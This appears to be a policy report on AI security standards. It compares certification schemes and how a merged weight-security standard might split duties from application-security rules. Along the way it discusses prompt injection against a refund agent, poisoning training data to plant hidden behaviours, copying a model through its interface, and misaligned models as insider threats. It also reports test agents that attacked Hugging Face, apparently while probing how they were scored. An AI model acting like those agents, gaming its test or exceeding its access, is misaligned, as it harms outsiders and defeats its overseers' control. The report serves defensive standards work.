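AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes that depends on attacking the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a certification for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the security area has nine requirements, including testing against attacks, filtering inputs, enforcing access privileges and preventing agents from taking unauthorised actions.

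Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, describes the steps. AIUC helps the company close gaps in its policies and technology, then attacks the live system with realistic scenarios, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Schellman then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. After certification, AIUC tests the agent at least once a quarter. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, reports that its certification involved thousands of scenarios and that AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI risk framework and two public lists of AI attacks and weaknesses, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10.

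Schellman says it does not advise the companies it assesses. But the test results come from AIUC, which also wrote the standard and helped the client prepare for it. A customer has to trust that AIUC tests a paying client as hard as an attacker would.

AIUC-1 relies on other standards for ordinary security. Bregkou finds that AIUC-1 has no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's 247 objectives, and that AIUC deliberately leaves 97 of those to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. These include physical security and staff vetting, so an AIUC-1 certificate alone shows little about who has physical access to servers. BSI now offers AIUC-1 certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display AIUC's mark on their STAR listings.

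| Scheme | Current version | Whom it binds | What it builds on | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | First edition, October 2026 | Nobody | ISO/IEC 22989 and 42001, among others | Nothing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | Organisations that claim to conform | UK code of practice, British and American guidelines | Process and controls |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Nobody yet | SP 800-53 | Controls, once NIST finishes them |
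| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody yet | Cybersecurity Framework | Nothing yet |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | v1.1, 2026 | Companies that join STAR for AI | Cloud Controls Matrix, ISO and SOC 2 audits | Controls and their maturity |
| AIUC-1 | Dated by quarter (Q2 2026 in Bregkou's comparison) | Companies that buy certification | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST, MITRE ATLAS, OWASP | Controls and test results |

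### Three companies and one customer-service agent

A furniture retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent reads customers' messages and photographs, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The retailer (the deployer) bought the agent from a software company (the application builder), which built it on a model rented from a developer (the model provider).

The cloud standard gives customers and providers separate columns of advice under each control. With a third column, the same method might divide the work on the agent like this:

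| Duty | Model provider | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist planted instructions | Trains the model to resist them and reports known weaknesses | Marks customers' text as untrusted and filters it | Decides which messages and files the agent may read |
| Limit permissions | Cannot see the agent's tools | Gives the agent its own account for each tool and enforces limits | Sets the refund limit and decides which actions need a person |
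| Protect customers' data | Keeps messages only as long as the contract allows | Keeps each retailer's data apart from the others' | Opens only the order records the agent needs |
| Keep logs | Records requests to the model | Records every action the agent takes | Reviews the records for odd refunds |
| Respond to an attack | Warns the builder of new weaknesses | Repairs the software and warns the retailer | Stops the agent and informs affected customers |
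| Test the whole agent after a change | ? | ? | ? |

Much of this follows from what each party knows and can change. The model provider does not know that its model can pay refunds, and the retailer cannot retrain the model. ETSI therefore requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can plan for them. Operators must then tell the agent's users.

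The last row is harder. Suppose the builder tests the agent thoroughly in March and the retailer tests it again before launch. In June the model provider replaces the model with a newer version. In July the builder connects the agent to the retailer's loyalty scheme, and in August the retailer raises the refund limit from €50 to €200 because customers complain about delays. Each company has made a sensible change to its own part, but by September nobody has tested the agent against attacks with all three changes in place.

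None of the three is an obvious choice to test the agent. The model provider tests its models without the retailer's tools. The builder has the skills but may test on a copy with invented customers and default limits. The retailer has the real settings but probably no staff who know how to attack an agent, and its contract may forbid attacks on a system it doesn't own.

Existing schemes only partly settle the question. Under ETSI's standard, operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support, but developers only "should" repeat the tests after a major update. A new setting makes fresh threat modelling compulsory, but the provision doesn't specify who must do it, and the principle it belongs to applies to both developers and operators. ETSI counts the builder as a developer, and also as an operator if it provides a contractual service to deploy the agent, so the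 principle covers all three companies.

The Alliance's catalogue assigns more of the work to the deployer. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits and that independent assessments cover its own configuration. An assessment of the settings would reveal the higher refund limit, but not whether a planted message could exploit it. AIUC's quarterly tests do attack the system, but if the builder holds the certificate, the tests may not use this retailer's settings. A new model could also run for up to three months before the next test.

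The cloud standard's general answer, in control 5.38, is that the parties should agree on who does what and write it down. The agent's builder seems best placed to run the tests, because it understands both the model's interface and the tools. The retailer would have to report changes to its limits and refuse updates that the builder had not tested. The model provider would have to announce new versions in advance and keep the old one available in the meantime. ETSI suggests something similar, with early access to new versions, but again only as a recommendation. An add-on for application security could make this agreement a separate control.

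### Whose product the agent is

ISO does not allow management standards to include product specifications, test methods or performance levels. This rule has little effect on weight protection, because the link out of an enclave is part of the developer's own premises. It matters more for an application, which the builder sells as a product.

A committee therefore could not require an agent to resist 99% of planted instructions, or specify the messages testers must send. The ban also applies to the retailer's agent, because it is part of the retailer's service to customers.

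The wholesaler's invoice agent is a less clear case. The wholesaler uses it in its own back office and doesn't sell it, so a committee might treat a rule for the agent like a rule for the office's locks. But the wholesaler could have bought the same software as the retailer. A standard for deployers in general would have to work for both, so its drafters would be wise to assume that the ban applies.

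Only some of the existing rules would pass this test. ETSI requires developers to have tested every model and application they release, which resembles an existing requirement in ISO/IEC 42001. It also requires them to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which is closer to a product specification. AIUC's tests would clearly be excluded under it. ISO's rule doesn't bind ETSI, the Alliance or AIUC, so all three can combine management duties with product requirements in one scheme.

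The Cloud Security Alliance's approach is the most useful for ISO's drafters to study. The Alliance describes STAR for AI as an extension to the scope of the ISO management systems, with the AI controls in a separate catalogue. The ISO standards stay free of product requirements, and the auditor still checks both sets of documents in one visit.

### What a management standard could contain

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a deployer has to plan for some attacks to succeed. Suppose one planted message in 200 gets past the retailer's defences and an attacker sends 1,000. About five should succeed, and the chance that none do is below 1%. Those five would cost the retailer €250 with a refund limit of €50, or €1,000 with a limit of €200. With no limit, the attacker would choose the amount.

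Limits on permissions therefore matter at least as much as the model's resistance to attack. They suit a management standard well because a refund limit for an agent is much like a spending limit for a clerk, which organisations already set internally. The standard could require a named manager to approve every tool and limit, and to review them whenever the agent changes. The limits also have to be enforced outside the model. If a limit exists only in the agent's instructions ("never refund more than €50"), an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it, whereas a payment system that rejects larger refunds does not process the attacker's message.

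Testing plans also fit, provided the standard lets the organisation choose the tests. The standard could require the plan to name the tester, the events that trigger a new test and the result that counts as a pass, and could require management to act on failures. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer would set its own pass mark, and could set it low.

Incident response needs the least new text, because ISO/IEC 27001 already has controls for it. An add-on would cover what differs for an agent: who may switch it off, how staff handle customers' requests while it is off, how to cancel its access to other systems, and which of its suppliers to warn. An agent can make many payments before anyone notices a problem, so the person on duty at night needs the authority to stop it without a director's approval.

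| Subject | In the management standard | In a product or test standard beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Who tests, after which changes, and what management does with the results | Which attacks to try, how many times, and what counts as a pass |
| Permissions | Who approves each tool and limit, and when they review it | The software lets its owner set limits and enforces them outside the model |
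| Incidents | Who may stop the agent, whom they tell, and how often they practise | The software stops within a set time and records every action |
| Suppliers | Which company retests the whole agent, and how much notice of changes it gets | A common format for test reports, with the model's version and the date |

The committee could probably avoid the justification study for a new certifiable standard by writing the left-hand column as guidance to ISO/IEC 27001, in the same form as the cloud standard. As with other add-ons, the controls would bind only firms that chose them.

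### What a test standard would have to fix

The right-hand column needs numbers. If a laboratory sends an agent 300 planted messages and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such messages would succeed. An attacker who sends 1,000 could still expect up to about ten successes. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. AIUC's thousands of scenarios are roughly the right number, although they also cover other risks, such as false answers and data leaks.

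The calculation holds only for the kinds of attack the laboratory tried. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the message, so testing with a fixed list of messages overstates the agent's security, and a builder could train its agent to pass the list. A useful standard would have to specify how much the testers know about the agent, how much time they have to adapt, and what an attack must achieve to count as a success, since making the agent read out its instructions is a much smaller failure than making it pay money.

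The attacks would go out of date quickly. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, and test messages that old would be of little use. The committee could put the method in an ISO standard and leave the collection of attacks to a body that can update it every few months, as AIUC does with its quarterly tests.

SC 27 has experience with product evaluation through the Common Criteria, but a smart card changes little after evaluation, while the retailer's agent changed three times in one summer. A test report for an agent would therefore need to name the model, tools and limits that the laboratory tested, and it should lapse when any of them changes. The management standard could then require the deployer to check that the report still matches the agent in use.

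## One merged standard or two linked ones

Several people and companies have argued for a single AI security standard, though they want to merge different things. The case for two linked standards depends more on inference, mainly from the narrow scope the SL5 Task Force chose for its draft.

### Calls for a single standard

The most general call comes from Schulman (2026), head of Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI applications. In *The Key Components of a Comprehensive AI Security Standard*, he objects that existing frameworks are mostly voluntary, differ on which systems are high-risk, and contain few specific controls. In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, he adds that departments of the same company may follow different frameworks. He wants an independent certification process and controls concrete enough to audit.

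Schulman's company could profit from such a standard, but his complaint about scattered guidance is fair. His proposal covers less than the title suggests. It includes trusted sources for software and data, testing against attacks, minimal access rights, monitoring, human approval of risky steps and incident response, but nothing specifically about the theft of weights. Such a standard would suit the wholesaler with the invoice agent but give a frontier developer little help against a foreign intelligence service. He also cites the GDPR and PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments, as signs that the digital world takes standards seriously. Both are specialised rules that exist alongside general ones.

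*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) makes a more technical case for a single framework, based on the fact that attackers combine methods. An attacker might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract proprietary training data at the same time, and two teams with separate lists could each record half of the attack. The report's framework sorts attacks on AI into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and adds 25 categories of harmful content.

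Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with others on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's gets full marks on all of them. Cisco chose the dimensions and did the marking, so this is weak evidence. The framework also classifies threats rather than setting requirements, and two separate standards could cite the same classification. Their argument therefore supports a shared vocabulary more than a merged standard.

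*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) comes closest to a proposal that a standards body could adopt. Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" to mean that nobody has secretly changed a model, its training data or the machines that run it. An attacker who alters a model could make it less capable or train it to write insecure code for certain users. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write one voluntary standard covering both tampering and theft, so that requirements aren't spread across "multiple competing frameworks". The standard would have three levels, matched to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would write the lowest first, because defences against states need more research.

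During development, the proposed standard would require the company to track where its data came from, keep records of each model version, have several people authorise sensitive actions, and watch for insider threats. During deployment, the company would have to prove to users which model and instructions they were dealing with, and periodically check that the weights on its servers matched the approved copy.

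This would cover theft and tampering in one standard for the same few companies. Banerjee and Aarne restrict their requirements to frontier systems, partly to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. The wholesaler has never trained a model and would have no use for the document. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal is a good argument for including integrity in a weight standard, but its scope is a reason not to extend that standard to the wholesaler.

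*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers both problems in one research and policy agenda, based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. Permission frameworks for AI agents rank third in importance, audit protocols seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells tests and audits to AI developers, and the agenda discloses that it could expand the company's market. The ranking shows that the people consulted regard both problems as pressing, but it doesn't imply that they favor a single standard, and the agenda treats agents as a separate theme.

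The best argument for merging is that two standards could leave gaps between them. A frontier developer runs agents and stores weights on connected machines. If two committees write two standards, each committee may assume that the other has covered a shared server, and each audit team may check only what its own standard covers. A single standard would give the developer one risk assessment, one owner for each risk and one set of definitions.

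### The case for two standards

The SL5 Task Force seems to prefer a separate standard, though this is an inference from its work, not a position it has announced. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the aim as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security that can withstand the most capable states. That aim does not cover controls such as refund limits for customer-service agents.

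The wholesaler, for example, could not run its invoice agent under the draft, even if it could afford the required measures. Thiergart and colleagues require a network with no outside connections, so the agent could not receive invoices by email. They also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from protected zones, and adopt government rules under which guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if staff keep secret material outside locked containers.

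Supporters of a merged standard can reply that it could have levels, as IEC 62443 does, with the wholesaler at the lowest. This would remove most of the burden, but the problems would still differ, because RAND's levels grade the protection of model weights, which the wholesaler does not have. An agent running behind SL5 defences could still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice that staff had let through.

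Two standards could also change at different speeds, since rules on buildings and chips have to stay fixed for years while tests for agents need frequent updates. In a merged standard, a dispute among national bodies about measures against state intelligence services could delay advice for firms that don't need those measures.

### Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can query a model many times through its paid interface and train an imitation on the answers. RAND and the SL5 draft both count this as a threat, but the draft's main defence is isolation, which does little to protect a model that paying customers use. An application security standard would probably cover the threat too, since ISO/IEC 27090 covers model stealing.

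If a rival wants a billion tokens of answers and spreads its requests over 1,000 accounts for 30 days, each account receives about 33,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words. A retailer's chat agent produces as much by giving 250 answers of 100 words a day. The provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, which no single customer can see.

The rival could also collect answers from the furniture retailer's agent. The retailer would notice odd questions on its website but has no model of its own to protect. The provider would see only that a good customer was using the service more. A weight standard would bind the provider and an application standard would bind the retailer, but neither would require the retailer to warn the provider unless the drafters had thought of this case. Merging the two standards would not create that duty either.

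### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens during training, but its effects may appear only in a deployer's product. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents required did not rise with model size, even though the larger models were trained on more data.

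They use the result to estimate how accurate a data filter has to be. At an average of 1,150 tokens, 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. They assume a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then have to place about 287 million poisoned tokens to get that many past the filter, or roughly three in every million tokens of the training data. With a filter that catches 99%, the figure falls to 29 million. The estimate is only illustrative, because it extends a result on much smaller models to one with 5 trillion parameters. It also assumes the filter never discards good data.

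A weight standard modeled on SL5 would cover this. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold outside data in a separate staging area, screen it, and have people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Developers must also record which detector version screened which data, so they can rescan it when detectors improve.

An application standard would cover a deployer that fine-tunes a rented model on its own records, such as a bank that uses old customer emails. Developers whose models are well behind the frontier would fall between the two standards. They have too little at stake for a state-level standard, and a standard written for deployers would have little on collecting data to train a model from scratch. Whatever that data contained would still pass to their customers. A merged standard would handle this better if its lower levels had rules on training data.

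### A compromised inference server

An inference server holds the weights and uses them to answer customers. An intruder who controls one might copy the weights, read customers' messages, or change the model or its instructions so that the answers serve the intruder.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the model even if an attacker controls the host computer. The chips would run only signed code, store their keys where the host cannot read them, and block its access to sensitive memory. Chips on sale do not yet do all this, and NVIDIA's published threat models exclude physical attacks. The proposed chips would mainly prevent theft, while the checks that Banerjee and Aarne propose would help detect changes to a model.

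The customers' messages are less well covered. The SL5 draft protects inputs and outputs, but privacy is not its stated reason for doing so. An application standard would cover the wholesaler's data, but the wholesaler cannot inspect the server. If the provider discovered an intruder, a weight standard would require it to find out whether the weights had been taken. Whether it told the wholesaler that someone had read its invoices would depend on the contract, data protection law and the provider's own incident procedures under ISO/IEC 27001.

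This threat is the weakest reason to merge the standards, because ISO/IEC 27001 already applies to the whole server and either standard would build on it. Two add-ons would need to share only one rule, on whom to notify.

### Weights on a cloud provider's machines

A developer that rents computing power depends on another company's guards, doors and cables. The weight standard would bind the developer, which would have to impose many of the measures on its provider by contract. Thiergart and colleagues call for such terms to cover subcontractors too. The cloud standard's control on shared roles offers a method for dividing the work, but the standard does not address state-level attackers.

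A bank might license a valuable model and run it in its own cloud account. A standard for developers would not apply to the bank, because it did not train the model, and an application standard might assume that deployers have no weights. But the bank's copy would be as useful to a thief as the developer's. A weight standard should therefore apply to whoever holds protected weights, including the bank and the cloud company as well as the developer. Each would have to implement only the measures it controls.

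### An agent inside the developer's network

Researchers at a frontier developer might give an agent access to a cluster to run experiments. If the agent then reads files it does not need, or tries to reach the machines that hold the model weights, the agent itself is an insider threat.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) or a compromised one as a distinct kind of insider threat. They note that defences against state attackers would stop much of what such a model might try, and they leave specific measures to later versions. Until then, the draft's rule on confining experiments that a model writes would give some protection.

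An application standard would have the most relevant rules, on permissions, logs and who may stop an agent. But it would not cover a research agent if its scope were products that organisations offer to customers. Banerjee and Aarne describe a suitable approach called AI control, in which a company assumes that its model may be compromised and restricts, isolates and monitors it. They recommend that governments fund research on AI control, but they leave it out of the measures they list for the standard. So even the merged standard with the most detailed outline would miss part of this threat.

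This threat is the most likely of the five to fall outside both standards. A scope that covers every agent an organisation runs, including those customers never use, would fix this.

### Which standard the Hugging Face incident belonged to

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR, which investigated independently and reported in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

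This incident was an intrusion for Hugging Face and a failure to contain a test for OpenAI. ISO/IEC 27001 applies to intrusions whether people or AI agents carry them out. A weight standard includes a relevant measure, network isolation, because agents on a network without outside connections would have had no route to another company. However, that measure is meant to prevent weight theft, and METR's account is not about weight theft. A developer could also run such tests outside the protected network, because the SL5 draft applies only to models that the developer designates.

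The incident does not fit the usual kind of application standard either. METR's explanation points to the agents' response to the test itself, not to instructions planted by an outsider, and the agents were not a product that customers were using. Yet the measures for deployed agents would have been relevant, particularly limits on what the agents could access and constant monitoring by someone able to stop them.

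The incident therefore fell outside both standards as their existing models define them, and a merged standard would also have missed it if its scope excluded internal tests. It also exposes a gap in how standards divide duties among companies. ETSI and the Cloud Security Alliance assign tasks to developers, builders, hosts and deployers, who have contracts with one another, but Hugging Face was a victim of the test and had no part in running it. A clause on incidents would have to cover outsiders whom an organisation's agents harm.

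### Five links between two standards

Two standards would need deliberate connections to avoid these gaps. The table gives five, with the kind of failure each would address.

| Link | What it would contain | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared clauses | One set of management clauses, taken from ISO/IEC 27001 by reference | Two risk assessments of the same server reach different conclusions |
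| Common asset list | Every copy of protected weights, every agent, and what each agent can read or change | Nobody notices that a research agent can reach the weights |
| Shared threat scale | RAND's attacker categories, with a target for each asset | An agent built to resist amateurs works inside a zone built to resist a state |
| Clause dividing duties | A named company for each test, warning and shutdown | A retailer sees signs of model copying and tells nobody |
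| One integrated audit | Findings that auditors pass from one standard to the other | Auditors treat a faulty access list as a problem for agents only |

The common asset list would bring the most benefit for the least effort. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 already has a control for an inventory of information and related assets, so the drafters would only need to specify the extra entries. A developer that had to list what each agent can access would find many of the paths from one problem to the other. The list would need frequent updates, because a new tool or permission can open a path in minutes.

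The drafters could add a rule to the list that any agent able to reach protected weights must meet the level declared for those weights, whichever standard normally covers the agent. The developer could then secure the agent to that level or cut its access, and cutting access would usually be cheaper.

A threat scale suits weights better than applications. RAND grades attackers partly by budget, which matters a good deal for stealing a well-guarded file. But sending a planted instruction costs almost nothing, so the wholesaler would learn little from declaring that it expects attackers with up to $10,000. For most deployers, an agent's permissions are a better guide to the possible damage, and the scale would matter only where an agent has access to something that a stronger attacker wants.

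Shared clauses work only if both standards use them. If both were control add-ons, a company could list all its controls in one Statement of Applicability, but if one became a standalone standard, the company would again have to reconcile two sets of rules on risk treatment.

An integrated audit becomes harder at the highest security levels. Few auditors will be competent to assess both a refund agent and a building shielded against radio emissions, and developers will not want auditors who specialize in agents inside such a building. A specialist team could assess the security of the weights and give the other auditors only the level achieved and any finding that affects agents. That would preserve most of the benefit of an integrated audit, although the other auditors would have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

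### Costs for three organisations

A rough count of controls shows which organizations a merged standard would burden. ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls, RAND's list for SL3 has 262, and an application module might have about 50, similar to AIUC-1. The sum of about 405 is too high because RAND's list includes general security measures that overlap with ISO/IEC 27001's controls.

| Organisation | Controls to consider in one merged standard | Controls to consider in two linked standards |
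|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 405 | 405 |
| Cloud host that stores weights and runs no agents for customers | 405 | 355 |
| Small deployer with one agent | 405 | 143 |

If a merged standard had all these controls in its own annex, a small deployer with no weights would have to justify leaving out 262 controls on weights. At ten minutes each, that would take about 44 hours, more than a working week. But the drafters could let a firm exclude the whole group with one sentence, which would remove nearly all of that work. The argument that separate standards would save small firms work therefore depends on how badly a committee might draft a merged one. It also depends on customers, who may ask a small supplier for the full certificate because they know the name.

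Audit fees would depend more on whether the standard requires its own certificate than on the number of documents. For the wholesaler, a third certificate would add 3.6 audit days, which would cost €1,440 to €4,500 at €400 to €1,250 a day. A set of add-on controls could avoid most of that fee.

The frontier developer would have to apply the same measures under either arrangement. With two standards, it would also have to keep more documents consistent and maintain the boundary between them, and mistakes at that boundary could do far more harm than the extra paperwork. The one practical advantage of separation for the developer would be that it could show customers the full results for its agents while keeping the details of its weight protection among a few people.

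A cloud host would benefit mainly from having a weight standard, whether merged or separate. If three developers each audit the same site for five days a year, one certificate that all three accept could replace most of those 15 days. The host would want the weight standard to cover only the halls that hold weights, so that its ordinary customers did not pay for shielded walls. Separate standards would make that limit easier to explain, though a certificate under a merged standard can also be scoped to those halls.

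### Laws and promises that could create demand

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit every year.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, applies these duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised "modification or transfer", and how they manage risks from using their own models internally. The first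 requirement covers both theft and tampering, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, and the second could cover research agents. The framework provisions impose no duties on ordinary deployers, so the law would create demand for a weight standard and for rules on a developer's own agents.

The provisions on the framework and the audit don't name a security standard. The developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry practice, but it chooses which ones. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the provisions don't list security measures for them to check. So a developer could cite ISO/IEC 27001 alone and have an auditor confirm that it did what it said it would.

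TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, has raised a related objection. In May 2026 its representative told a committee that the bill would make private firms decide on AI safety compliance "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to the Daily Herald. TechNet was arguing against the audit requirement, but its objection is also a reason to write a standard before the audits begin.

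The engrossed act also lets a state agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the act. The federal document must require equivalent audits and address incident reporting. An ISO standard could not qualify by itself because it is not federal. A NIST overlay is federal, but it would need added audit and reporting duties.

The engrossed text defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack by agents that hurt nobody would have to qualify another way, such as through deception that subverts the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to report few incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A management standard could fill that gap by setting a lower threshold.

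California is regulating auditors first. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. According to *SB 813* (2026), a page in CalMatters' bill database, the law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, though none are named in the summary. Because the law covers AI systems as well as models, the groups could also look at standards for applications. An earlier California law requires large frontier developers to explain how they use national and international standards.

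The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These rules resemble ISO/IEC 27006-1, which governs certifiers, more than ISO/IEC 27001, which governs the companies they audit. California may therefore have registered auditors before it has decided what security standards they should audit against.

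On 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a security standard, and the auditor would still need criteria to audit against. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the few companies that a standard for securing model weights would concern. They could agree on one much faster than ISO's members could vote on it, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so each is also free to choose its own.
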